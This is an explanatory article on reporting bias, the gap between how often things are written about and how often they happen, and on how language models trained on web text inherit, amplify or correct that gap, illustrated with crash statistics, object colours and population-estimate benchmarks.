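# How language models misjudge facts that people rarely write down

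## What kinds of fact does text leave out?

In research on language and artificial intelligence, reporting bias is the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens or is true. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, although everyone breathes all day and hardly anyone commits a murder. In their 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme used counts like these to warn researchers building programs to collect general knowledge from text that how often a claim appears is a poor guide to how often it is true. The warning now applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they get most of their knowledge from the same kind of writing.

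### From a collection of text to a chatbot

Most developers publish only an outline of how they make a model. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, says in a few lines that it trained its autumn models on public internet text, public and private datasets, some user data, and text generated by other models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models, so Olmo 3 is the better example to follow in detail.

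The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam, adult pages, very short pages and everything that an automatic classifier did not recognise as English, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion documents. Web pages make up 76% of the final mix, academic PDFs 14%, computer code 7%, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together 0.04%. The mix contains about 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words and fragments of words.

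Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats one exercise over this collection. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next would have received a slightly higher probability. Nobody marks which sentences are true, important or typical.

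A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its pretraining collection. Olmo 3's cutoff is the end of December 2024, but some parts of its collection end earlier, such as its copy of Wikipedia, which stops in March 2023.

After pretraining, a model can continue documents but does not yet behave like an assistant. The Olmo team trained theirs on a further 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. They then trained it on example conversations to imitate, on pairs of better and worse answers to teach it a preference, and finally on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as maths problems and short programs. These later stages can supply a fact that the web lacks only if somebody writes it into an example or sets a task that cannot be solved without it.

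### What next-word prediction rewards

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the quantity that pretraining makes as small as possible:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of texts in the collection, p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to a text x, and E is the average over texts. The loss L is lowest when p̂ equals p, that is, when the model produces each text exactly as often as people wrote it. Facts about the world affect the loss only through what people wrote.

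Gordon and Van Durme point out that people rarely write "a yellow pencil" but do write "a blue pencil". Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten real pencils are yellow and the rest blue, but that writers who mention the colour write "blue" seven times in ten and "yellow" the other three. On that text, a model that gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 and "yellow" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms), while a model that gives the true shares, 0.1 and 0.9, has a loss of 1.64. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the model towards a probability of 0.7 for "blue".

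Checking facts before training would not help, because every sentence in this imaginary collection could be true. The distortion comes from which true things people chose to write down. The model could still be right about pencils when someone asks about them directly, since the same collection may contain a history of pencil-making that explains why so many are yellow, and the model has to predict that text too. The formula shows that any accuracy about the world is a by-product of pretraining.

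### Why writers skip the obvious

The usual explanation for why text rarely mentions yellow pencils goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) treats talk as a cooperative activity in which each person expects the others to contribute what the shared purpose calls for. One of these expectations, the maxim of quantity, is that people say as much as the purpose requires and no more. Grice compared this to two people mending a car. If one needs four screws, he expects the other to hand him four, "rather than two or six".

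Grice had doubts about the second half, which is the half that matters for reporting bias. He allowed that saying too much might merely waste time, and that a separate maxim about relevance might already cover it. But he also thought that surplus information can mislead, because hearers look for a point in it. In another of his examples, somebody asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The remark is true, as it would be of nearly any bank clerk, but making it suggests that this one might be tempted to steal.

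Stating the obvious can mislead readers, even when space isn't limited. If a novelist introduces "the man with two legs", readers will expect another man with only one. What counts as obvious also depends on what the writer has already said. Gordon and Van Durme observe that writers who have called someone a Canadian citizen are less likely to add that she was born in Canada, but would probably mention it if she was born in Egypt.

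Grice was describing conversation, in which each side has some idea of what the other knows. Someone writing a web page has to guess what readers know, and the guesses differ by genre. A children's cookbook, for example, does mention that the oven is hot. Gordon and Van Durme add a simpler motive, which is that people write about what they find interesting or care about. Reports of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed and people hurt, but few count the chipmunks harmed.

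### Six reasons for a gap

Conversational norms explain only some of these omissions. The table sorts unwritten facts by why they are missing, and its first two examples come from Gordon and Van Durme.

| Why the fact is missing | Example | What might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Too obvious to say | A man has two legs | Sentences that take it for granted; pictures |
| Unusual but trivial | A scratch on somebody's left bicep | Looking, on the rare occasion when it matters |
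| Hard to put into words | The feel of dough that needs no more kneading | Practice, demonstration, recordings from sensors |
| Known only in a workshop, a place or a spoken language | Which of a village's wells turns salty in late summer | Interviews, recordings, paid local experts |
| Found but not published | A drug trial that showed no benefit and stayed in a drawer | Public registers of trials, release of old files |
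| Too recent | The result of an election held after the training cutoff | Web search, or a newer model |

The remedies in the last column are not interchangeable. Web search will find last week's election result but not the salty well. A larger crawl of the same kind of web page will add mentions of both blue and yellow pencils, and may not change the proportion between them.

The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. A baker could write ten pages about dough, and the reader would still need to practice with some. Undocumented knowledge could be put into words but has not been written where a model could read it. For example, someone could find out about the wells by spending an afternoon asking people in the village. Gordon and Van Durme also mention things that people learn by handling objects before they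 can speak, such as that "you can't grab something that's out of reach". That fact is easy to put into words, so it belongs with the obvious facts, however people came to learn it.

A good deal of what people write never reaches a model. The Olmo team's crawler for academic papers did not bypass paywalls. The team's filters dropped PDFs that were more than 30% tables and kept only English, so Olmo 3 would not learn from a farmers' forum in Swahili even if it is on the open web. Developers can fill some gaps by buying data. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists non-public data from third parties and data from labelling services and paid contractors among the model's training material. Such data could plausibly include undocumented knowledge, but a list of sources doesn't show how much.

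A model's knowledge of recent events can thin out before its training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* page lists training data up to July 2025 for this model, which was released that October, but "reliable" knowledge only up to February. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page explains the reliable date as the one up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and for that newer model both dates are June 2026. The Haiku system card lists public internet text only up to February 2025, which suggests that the last five months of data came from other sources. Some thinning before the cutoff is likely anyway, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. The newest models that Anthropic lists, including Claude Fable 5.2, also stop at June 2026, so someone who consults them in December without web search gets information that is about six months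 out of date.

### Lacking a fact, misweighing it, failing to use it

Gaps in text can accompany three kinds of failure. A model may lack a fact, have it but misjudge how common the thing it describes is, or have it but not apply it when it is relevant. Unpublished, local and very recent facts mostly lead to the first failure, because reasoning cannot recover something like the result of an unreported trial. Obvious facts are more likely to lead to the other two.

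Kalai and colleagues analyze what happens when training text leaves out arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand of them is no help with the next. Some birthdays appear in the text many times, some once (in an obituary, say) and some never. The share that appear only once is a fair estimate of how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. They use it to show that if 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when every sentence in the text is correct. This lower bound assumes that the model's probabilities still roughly match the text, as they tend to after pretraining. It does not apply to the number of legs a man has, because that follows a pattern a model can learn.

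Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess always has a better expected score. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

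However, a model's wrong answer is weak evidence that it lacks the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. First, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and counted the fact as stored if the model could complete the passage. Then they asked ordinary questions about the same fact, in two phrasings and in both directions (where a band played its first concert, and which band first played there). The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to produce roughly a quarter to a third of them when asked directly. Letting the models reason before answering cut that to 11–12%.

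Calderon and colleagues would use more data or a larger model when a model lacks a fact, and later training or more reasoning when it holds the fact but can't access it. Their test doesn't measure how many unwritten facts a model holds, since every fact in it came from an encyclopedia.

Errors about how common something is are harder to notice. A model can correctly state that people breathe, that some people commit murder, and that pencils come in yellow and blue, and it can pass any true-or-false test on these facts. The error appears only when someone asks for a proportion or acts on one.

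The best-known example of a fact that a model has but does not apply circulated on social media in February 2026. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, cite a follow-up in which only five of 53 models got this right every time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes a wrong answer that calls walking "definitely faster and more convenient".

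These models had probably learned where cars get washed, and an experiment on one of them supports this. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question twenty times and got no correct answers. When the instructions made the model describe the situation and the task before answering, it was right in 85% of trials. Those instructions did not mention that the car must be at the car wash, so the model had presumably already learned this, though the experiment covered only one model and one question.

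A correct answer needs the same suspicion, because a model may say "drive" only because it defaults to driving as the safe reply to walk-or-drive questions. Li and colleagues therefore propose asking a second time without the requirement that the car be at the car wash. The user now wants to buy a gift card there and can walk. If the model still answers "drive", its first answer did not depend on where the car had to be.

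## How far does what people write depart from what happens?

Gordon and Van Durme picked the comparison between murder and breathing, like the others in their set, because nobody seriously doubts the true answer. Nearly everyone has a spleen, for example, and a race has at least as many losers as winners. If people wrote about such things in proportion to how often they occur, the counts would match these facts.

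### Counting words and counting claims

The word counts come from Brants and Franz's *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1* (2006), a Google dataset that lists sequences of one to five English words and how often each occurs on public web pages. According to Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, the dataset leaves out any word that occurs fewer than 200 times. It doesn't include the sentences the counts came from, so a mention of murder in a detective novel adds as much to the total as one in a court report.

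Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. Knext analyses the grammar of each sentence, translates it into logic and removes the particulars, so a sentence about somebody's tired eyes could yield "A person may have eyes". They had 73 million distinct claims extracted from news reports, old books, Wikipedia, blogs and other sources.

| What the text mentions | Web count | Times Knext extracted the claim |
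|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
| Spleen | 47,216 | 1,568 |
| Murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| Breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| Hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| Inhaled | 984,613 | 5,617 |
| Exhaled | 168,985 | 4,052 |
| Was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| Was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

Web pages mention people's eyes about 390 times as often as their spleens. Nobody knows how often people are late, but few are late fifteen times as often as they are on time.

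The size of the gap between what people write and what happens depends partly on how one counts. People inhale as often as they exhale, but "inhaled" outnumbers "exhaled" by nearly six to one in the web count and by only 1.4 to one in Knext's. Part of the web gap probably comes from phrases like "inhaled steroids", which don't describe anyone breathing in. Murder outnumbers breathing in the web count, but breathing is ahead in Knext's because Knext discards any claim about murdering that doesn't mention a victim, which removes most mentions of murder.

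Races give a similar result. "Won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. Losers might prefer politer wording, so Gordon and Van Durme also counted phrases saying that someone ran in, entered, took part in or participated in the race, and found only 22,512. "Won the Academy Award" also occurs more often than "nominated for the Academy Award", 15,098 times to 4,551.

Repetition does help to weed out nonsense. Knext extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. In an earlier evaluation of 480 Knext claims, people rated claims extracted only once as less acceptable than those extracted repeatedly, but repetition beyond the second extraction made hardly any difference.

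The distortion can arise even when people enter the facts by hand, as developers largely did for Cyc, a store of general knowledge. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, recalled that the program at one point inferred that everyone born before 1900 had been famous, because its records of earlier times included only famous people.

These examples show that large gaps exist but not how common they are, since Gordon and Van Durme chose the examples and had no list of true frequencies to sample from.

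### Mentions per occurrence

A simple formula describes all of these counts:

expected mentions = occurrences × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the average number of mentions that one occurrence of an event produces in a body of text. It can be tiny, as with breathing. People take more than a hundred trillion breaths a day worldwide, so even counting only one day's breaths, "breathed" appears less than once per hundred million breaths. The rate can also be far above 1, as with a murder that people still write about a century later.

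Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about what people report, which amount to claims about what raises or lowers this rate:

1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. Hardly anyone writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it". People do write that they crashed the car and it was totalled, because the damage could have been slight.
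2. The more people value something, the more they write about it, even when it is unsurprising. A description of someone may well include brown hair, common as it is. Unusual hair gets more attention still: "brown hair" leads "red hair" by only 594,997 to 382,989.
3. Unusual facts go unmentioned if they are trivial, like the scratched bicep.
4. Reporting varies by genre. Sports pages cover matches more heavily than crimes, and a celebrity tabloid has different priorities again.
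5. Some basic knowledge hardly ever appears as a statement, such as that walking involves moving one's legs or that solid objects keep their shape.

The hypotheses are plausible, but they can lead to opposite predictions. People value their health, which should raise the reporting rate for heart disease, but they also expect old people to have heart trouble, which should lower it. Finding the actual rate therefore requires measuring it.

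For some purposes, the frequencies found in text are the right ones to use, even when they misrepresent the world. Gordon and Van Durme note that a program that analyses grammar needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", but not on how often cats meow.

### Crashes on the road and in the air

Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" and compared the counts with official figures for crashes in the United States in 2006. The last three columns below are calculated from their figures.

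| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash | Share of crashes | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 | 97.7% | 67% |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 | 2.3% | 10% |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 | 0.002% | 23% |

Someone who treated the number of mentions as the number of crashes would think that one plane crashes for every three cars. In the official figures, one plane crashes for every 52,000 cars. The error also changes which form of travel looks safer. Cars travelled about 1.7 trillion miles that year and planes 6.6 billion, so crashes per mile make flying about 200 times safer than driving, while mentions per mile make it look about 88 times as dangerous.

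The figure of 7,300 mentions per crash needs several qualifications. First, it uses Gordon and Van Durme's count of 83 plane crashes. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Accidents by Mode* lists 1,603 air accidents for 2006, of which 1,515 were in general aviation, which includes private flying. The count of 83 must leave out nearly all of those, although people who write "plane crash" often mean a small private plane. Using all 1,603 accidents lowers the rate to about 377 mentions per crash.

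The number of car crashes is too low for this purpose. The Bureau counts pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles separately, as light trucks, but people would often call their 3.4 million crashes "car crashes". Its road figures also leave out crashes that the police didn't record. Including both groups would lower the reporting rate for car crashes and widen the gap.

A more serious problem is that the crashes come from one country in 2006, while the 603,933 mentions come from English web pages that cover any country and period, as well as films and novels. This matters less for comparing vehicles than for the absolute rates, because mentions of car crashes also span many years and countries. Even with private flying included, planes get over 900 times as many mentions per crash as cars. The mismatch could account for that gap only if plane crashes were about 900 times as common, relative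 to car crashes, in the other years and places that people write about, and nothing suggests a difference that large.

The count of mentions is also uncertain because it depends on how the search is worded. "Plane crash" is a set phrase, but a car crash may be called a collision, a wreck or a pile-up. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) searched for 6,048 academic papers in two large training collections and got much lower counts when it used a different format for the same papers. It concluded that such counts are "unreliable and impractical" as a measure of how prevalent a paper is.

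### The same gap in newer text

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News in the same year. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of these deaths and 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the country that year, the ratio was over 18,000, though some of the articles on terrorism presumably don't report a death.

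News departs especially far from what happens. Doppa, Sorower and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Rules from Incomplete Examples via Implicit Mention Models*, point out that it favours what is newsworthy, which tends to be rare. The rarest events are then the most likely to be reported, so a rare event can be mentioned more often than a common one. The three outlets also had very similar priorities despite their different politics, so averaging them would remove little of the distortion.

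In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how often each country's name appears in the text used to train OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. France appears 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil has about 15 times the area. That is about 380 mentions per square kilometre for France and eight for Brazil.

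This comparison is only loosely related to the crash calculation, because area is not an event that people report. But it shows that mention counts can be badly misleading for a particular pair of countries and still be somewhat informative overall. Across 215 countries and territories, mentions and area had a correlation of 0.62 (on logarithmic scales, where 1 would be a perfect match). Someone who always guessed that the more frequently mentioned country was larger would be right fairly often.

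### Why a bigger collection does not help

As with the blue and yellow pencils, ten times as much text of the same kind would leave the proportions about the same, with planes still at 23% of the crash mentions. The extra text would reduce random error and so give a more precise estimate of occurrences multiplied by reporting rate, but it would give no way to separate the two.

When we know neither how often something happens nor how often it is reported, some reporting rate will make any frequency fit a single count. The table keeps the total number of crashes fixed and divides it in three ways, with mentions per crash in brackets.

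| Vehicle | Actual crashes | If all three vehicles crashed equally often | If every crash got equal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.34 million (0.4) | 1.48 million (1.18) | 2.96 million (0.59) |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 (2.7) | 1.48 million (0.18) | 0.46 million (0.59) |
| Aeroplane | 83 (7,300) | 1.48 million (0.41) | 1.02 million (0.59) |

All three columns predict the same mention counts, so the counts cannot show which column is right. A reader who treats text as a fair sample of the world assumes the third.

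Adding a different kind of text does not make it possible to work out true frequencies from counts alone. Counting three kinds of crash in two collections, each from a different genre, gives six counts. These depend on nine unknowns: three true frequencies and six reporting rates, one for each kind of crash in each genre. A third genre would add three counts and three reporting rates, so there would still be three more unknowns than counts.

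Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe the same difficulty in machine learning, where a program often has some confirmed examples of a category and many other items that nobody has checked. Medical records, for example, list the illnesses that doctors have diagnosed but rarely the ones a patient does not have. If 2% of records mention an illness, it could be that 2% of patients have it and doctors diagnose every case, or that 20% have it and doctors diagnose one in ten. The records alone are not enough to determine the true share, which statisticians therefore call "not identifiable" from them.

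Text is in one respect a worse guide than medical records to how often something happens. If doctors correctly diagnose 2% of patients with an illness, at least 2% have it, because each patient counts only once. Mentions of plane crashes set no such minimum on the number of crashes, because writers can mention one crash thousands of times and novelists can describe crashes that never happened.

### What can separate the two

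The most direct remedy is to count the events independently. Dividing the number of mentions by the number of crashes gives the reporting rate, as in the crash table. Someone who already knows the reporting rate can work backwards from the mentions to the number of crashes.

Counting every event in a small part of the world may be enough to estimate how often such events get written down. Bekker and Davis describe methods that take a group in which every case is known to belong to the category and use the share that is labelled to estimate how often cases get labelled overall. For crashes, one could take a town where the police log every collision, find the share that the local paper reports, and apply that share to other towns. The estimate would depend on other papers reporting a similar share of crashes.

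An assumption about reporting rates can also make it possible to compare how often two things happen without knowing how often either does. Writers probably have no reason to mention a broken left arm more readily than a broken right one. If the two rates are equal, they cancel, and the ratio of mentions estimates the ratio of fractures, though not the number of people who broke an arm. For planes and cars, the reporting rates differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and this difference can't be detected from the counts alone.

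Another approach is to record the same scene in a way that doesn't depend on what people choose to say. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) compared photograph captions with separate labels of the objects present to estimate how likely a caption is to leave out an object that is in the picture. Of 73 kinds of object, the one left out most was mentioned only about half as often as it appeared.

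They then trained a program to make two separate estimates for each picture, using only the captions:

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned if present) × P(present) + P(mentioned if absent) × P(absent)

Here P is a probability given the picture. The program could use the pictures to improve its estimate of what was present without seeing the object labels, because bicycles that nobody mentions look much like those that people do mention. A count of the word "bicycle" doesn't include this visual evidence.

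Outside information here means information from outside the counts, and some of it is in text. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, for example, publishes its accident table on the web. Sentences also reveal things that their writers take for granted, and Gordon and Van Durme recommend this as one source. The argument about counts therefore shows that counting is limited, but it leaves open how much a language model can recover from the rest of what it reads.

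## Do language models repeat the distortion, worsen it or correct it?

In early tests, language models repeated the distortion in text and sometimes made it worse. In later tests, larger models corrected it for one kind of fact, the typical colours of objects. The evidence on proportions and quantities is thinner and less encouraging. Models tested in 2025 did better than blind guessing, but hardly better than someone who knew only the average for the whole population. The results disagree partly because the tests don't all measure the same thing.

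### Three things a test can measure

Suppose a researcher wants to know how common a model takes plane crashes to be, compared with car crashes. There are three ways to find out:

1. Look at the probabilities the model gives to sentences, such as how likely it makes "plane" and "car" in "They died in a ___ crash".
2. Ask the model directly what share of fatal crashes involve planes.
3. Have the model write a thousand stories about journeys and count the crashes of each kind.

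A model can be accurate when asked directly how often planes crash, yet far off when it completes an ordinary sentence or writes a story. Because writers over-report plane crashes, even a model that matched its training text perfectly would overstate how often they happen when completing an ordinary sentence. A direct question resembles a passage, perhaps from a safety report, in which an accurate figure comes next. Story writers also have a reason to include a crash, since few readers want to read about uneventful journeys.

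Skew in a model's sentences or stories is sometimes appropriate, since someone who asks for a thriller doesn't want crimes at their true frequency. The skew does harm when people treat the output as a sample of the world, for example when a company has a model play a thousand customers and counts their answers.

Sentence probabilities also depend on grammar and phrasing, which have nothing to do with how common the thing described is. In the first study below, the verb to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability after "The person is" was "let".

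### Breathing and murder again

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison using three well-known models of the time: Google's BERT, Facebook's RoBERTa and OpenAI's GPT-2. They chose about twenty things that people do or that happen to them, and used published American statistics to estimate how often each occurs in a lifetime. To measure how often each is mentioned in text, they counted phrases such as "person is breathing" in the Google dataset that Gordon and Van Durme had used. They then gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The person is ___" and recorded the probability each model assigned to each verb.

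They then turned each set of numbers into shares and measured how far the shares in text and in the models were from those in life, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(a) × log( p(a) / q(a) )

p(a) is the share of action a in real life, q(a) is its share in the text or the model, and the sum runs over all the actions. D is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they move apart. All three models were further from the real-life shares than the text was. The raw text counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77. The table gives some of the shares.

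| Action | Life | Text | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 52.6% | 9.2% | 17.4% | 0.9% |
| Breathing | 24.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Blinking | 12.6% | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Getting married | under 0.000001% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 22.6% |
| Dying | under 0.000001% | 15.5% | 3.7% | 16.6% |
| Being murdered | under 0.000001% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% |

Shwartz and Choi concluded that models partly overcome reporting bias, because they give some probability to things that text hardly mentions, but that they exaggerate rare and newsworthy events even more than text does. Their figures support the claim about exaggeration better for RoBERTa than for GPT-2 or BERT. The ratio of being murdered to breathing is 8.5 to one in the text, 9.7 to one in RoBERTa, 4.6 to one in GPT-2 and 2.5 to one in BERT.

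The divergence scores are also unreliable. The formula weights each action by its share of life, so the scores mostly reflect thinking, breathing and blinking. Thinking makes up more than half of the "life" column, at 50,000 thoughts a day, a figure from a website called Subliminal Pro. BERT's shares for all three actions are closer to life than the text's are, which is hard to reconcile with its worse score. A share of zero, like RoBERTa's for blinking, would make the divergence infinite unless the calculation adjusted for it.

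In another test in the same paper, the models continued short stories. After "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," an even older model, GPT, wrote that "the water started running in a steady stream". The smallest GPT-2 wrote "the fire broke out", and the largest wrote that "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere". With other settings for picking words, the largest GPT-2 wrote that water gushed out of the sink. When the story was about a man who received a parking ticket, both sizes of GPT-2 wrote that he was arrested.

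When Shwartz and Choi had models choose the more plausible of two causes or effects, the best model was right 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always giving the more common answer. These models were bad at predicting consequences in general, so their predictions of blood and fire may be due as much to that weakness as to training text that favors dramatic events.

### What colour is a banana?

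Shwartz and Choi tested colours too, but they took the correct answers from Wikipedia, so their answer key included blue as a colour for cats. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues avoided this problem by paying online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They rejected any batch in which the worker rated spinach as less than half green.

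Of the objects studied, 198 have one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 have a few, such as apples, and 115 can be almost any colour, such as cars. In Google's collection of digitised books, writers put a colour before about 6% of mentions of single-colour objects and 20% of mentions of any-colour objects. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana". These figures are strong evidence that writers leave out a colour when readers can guess it.

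Paik and colleagues then tested 14 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT on sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". They compared each model's ranking of the colours with the rankings from the human ratings and the book counts. The models had learned what people write about the colours of things better than the actual colours. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the best models of each type averaged about 42 against the human ratings and 63 against the book counts.

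Whether the models made the bias worse depends on which ones count. Averaged over all 14, their answers for single-colour objects were about 5% further from people's than the book counts were. The best version of RoBERTa was somewhat closer to people than the books were. Even so, simply picking the colour that appears most often before the object's name in books worked slightly better than RoBERTa at naming the usual colour of single-colour objects, at 44% against 43%. (CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, recovered the colours better than the text-only models did.)

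A year later, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested the same objects on much larger models, with up to 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 0.3 billion for RoBERTa. The models completed the sentence "It is known that most bananas have the color ___". In some runs, the prompt also included five worked examples with other objects. The table shows how often each source picked the colour that people rated most common.

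| Source of the answer | All objects | Single-colour objects |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in digitised books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, large | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-3, smallest, five examples | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3, largest, no examples | 55.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-3, largest, five examples | 63.1% | 82.3% |
| PaLM, largest, no examples | 42.6% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, largest, five examples | 64.9% | 80.8% |

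The comparison favours RoBERTa because its score uses the best of ten wordings for each object. With one fixed wording, RoBERTa scored 7.3%, slightly below the 9% expected from picking a colour at random.

As the models grew, their answers also moved away from the book counts. With five examples, the smallest GPT-3 matched the books better than it matched people, by 42 to 25 on the 100-point scale, while the largest matched people better, by 62 to 56. If size had only helped the models memorise which words appear together, the match with the books should have kept rising.

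Many of the remaining errors were defensible answers. Liu and colleagues looked at ten of PaLM's mistakes on single-colour objects and found one clear error, calling a picnic basket red. The others were cases like calling mangoes yellow when the raters preferred orange.

PaLM's score rose from 53% to 81% when it was given five examples with other objects. Those examples could not have taught it what colour carrots are, so PaLM must already have had much of this knowledge, and the examples made it clearer what kind of answer was expected. Older models may also have scored low partly because the question was unclear, although RoBERTa reached only 15% with five examples.

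### Why colour may be an easy case

The colour test measures only whether a model can identify the most common of 11 colours. A model that puts the share of yellow bananas at 40% gets the same mark as one that puts it at 95%, as long as yellow comes first. But questions about crashes and illnesses are usually about the share itself.

People also write down typical colours, in places such as dictionaries, seed catalogues and books for small children. The word "most" may lead a model to draw on those passages. When Liu and colleagues replaced "most" with "some", the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 fell from 55.5% to 27.3%, and with "few" it fell to 22.5%. They suggest that writers may seldom use "most" with an unusual colour, which would give a model a clue to what is typical that it could not get from counting the words "green banana".

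The colour of carrots stays the same for decades, so one accurate sentence can settle it, while the share of 45-year-old women with diabetes depends on the year, the country and the definition. Paik and colleagues also tested only familiar objects, dropping any that Wikipedia mentions fewer than 25 times. Liu and colleagues thought it premature to generalise from colour to other visual knowledge.

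### Asking for the numbers

Two benchmarks from 2025 ask for shares and averages. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) drew 169 tasks from ten American data sources, including the census, health surveys and FBI arrest statistics. One task concerns how marijuana use varies with age. They put each task to the models in two ways that match the first two measures above:

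- **As a question about a person.** "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" The probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" count as its estimate.
- **As a question about probability.** The model picks a range, such as 20–25%, for the chance that a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana.

A score of 0 means no better than an uninformed guess, such as treating every answer as equally likely, and 100 means indistinguishable from the real data. On the 75 simpler tasks, the best openly available models scored 22 with the first method and 41 with the second. On tasks that combined two to five characteristics, such as age, sex and income, the scores were 17 and 33. Asking directly was clearly better, but the first method is a little unfair because the model isn't told to answer as a random 16-year-old would. If most people would say "no", a model that always says "no" is giving the most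 likely answer.

Plečko and colleagues calculated the score for answering each question with the same overall average for every group, whatever their age or income. This approach scored 46 on the harder tasks they used to test OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and none of the models did appreciably better. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 web search on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, and it scored zero again on all of them.

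In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out memorised answers. They filtered large datasets by randomly chosen conditions to produce 178 averages that probably nobody had published, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models had to give a best estimate and a range of likely values. For comparison, the researchers took the average of a few randomly chosen members of each group.

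Compared with an estimate from five random members, o4-mini's was closer to the truth 74% of the time for health, 51% for company finance and 37% for salaries. Against an estimate from thirty members, it was closer 38%, 51% and 9% of the time. An estimate about as accurate as one from a handful of members can still be useful when no data are available, and combining o4-mini's estimate with a small sample was usually more accurate than using the sample alone.

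All the models Renda and colleagues compared tended to guess too high. Reporting bias could explain the overestimates in company finance, where the press covers big funding rounds and ignores small ones. It's a less obvious explanation for high guesses about salaries or cholesterol, and the benchmark doesn't test for causes. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) also found systematic overestimates when four models simulated people's answers about their mental health.

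The newest models in the two 2025 benchmarks date from that spring, so current models may well do better, but later work suggests the difficulty remains. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' predictions of survey answers with a rule that predicts the survey's overall average for every group. The models picked up some differences between groups, but their predictions were precise enough to beat this rule in only 7 of 164 comparisons.

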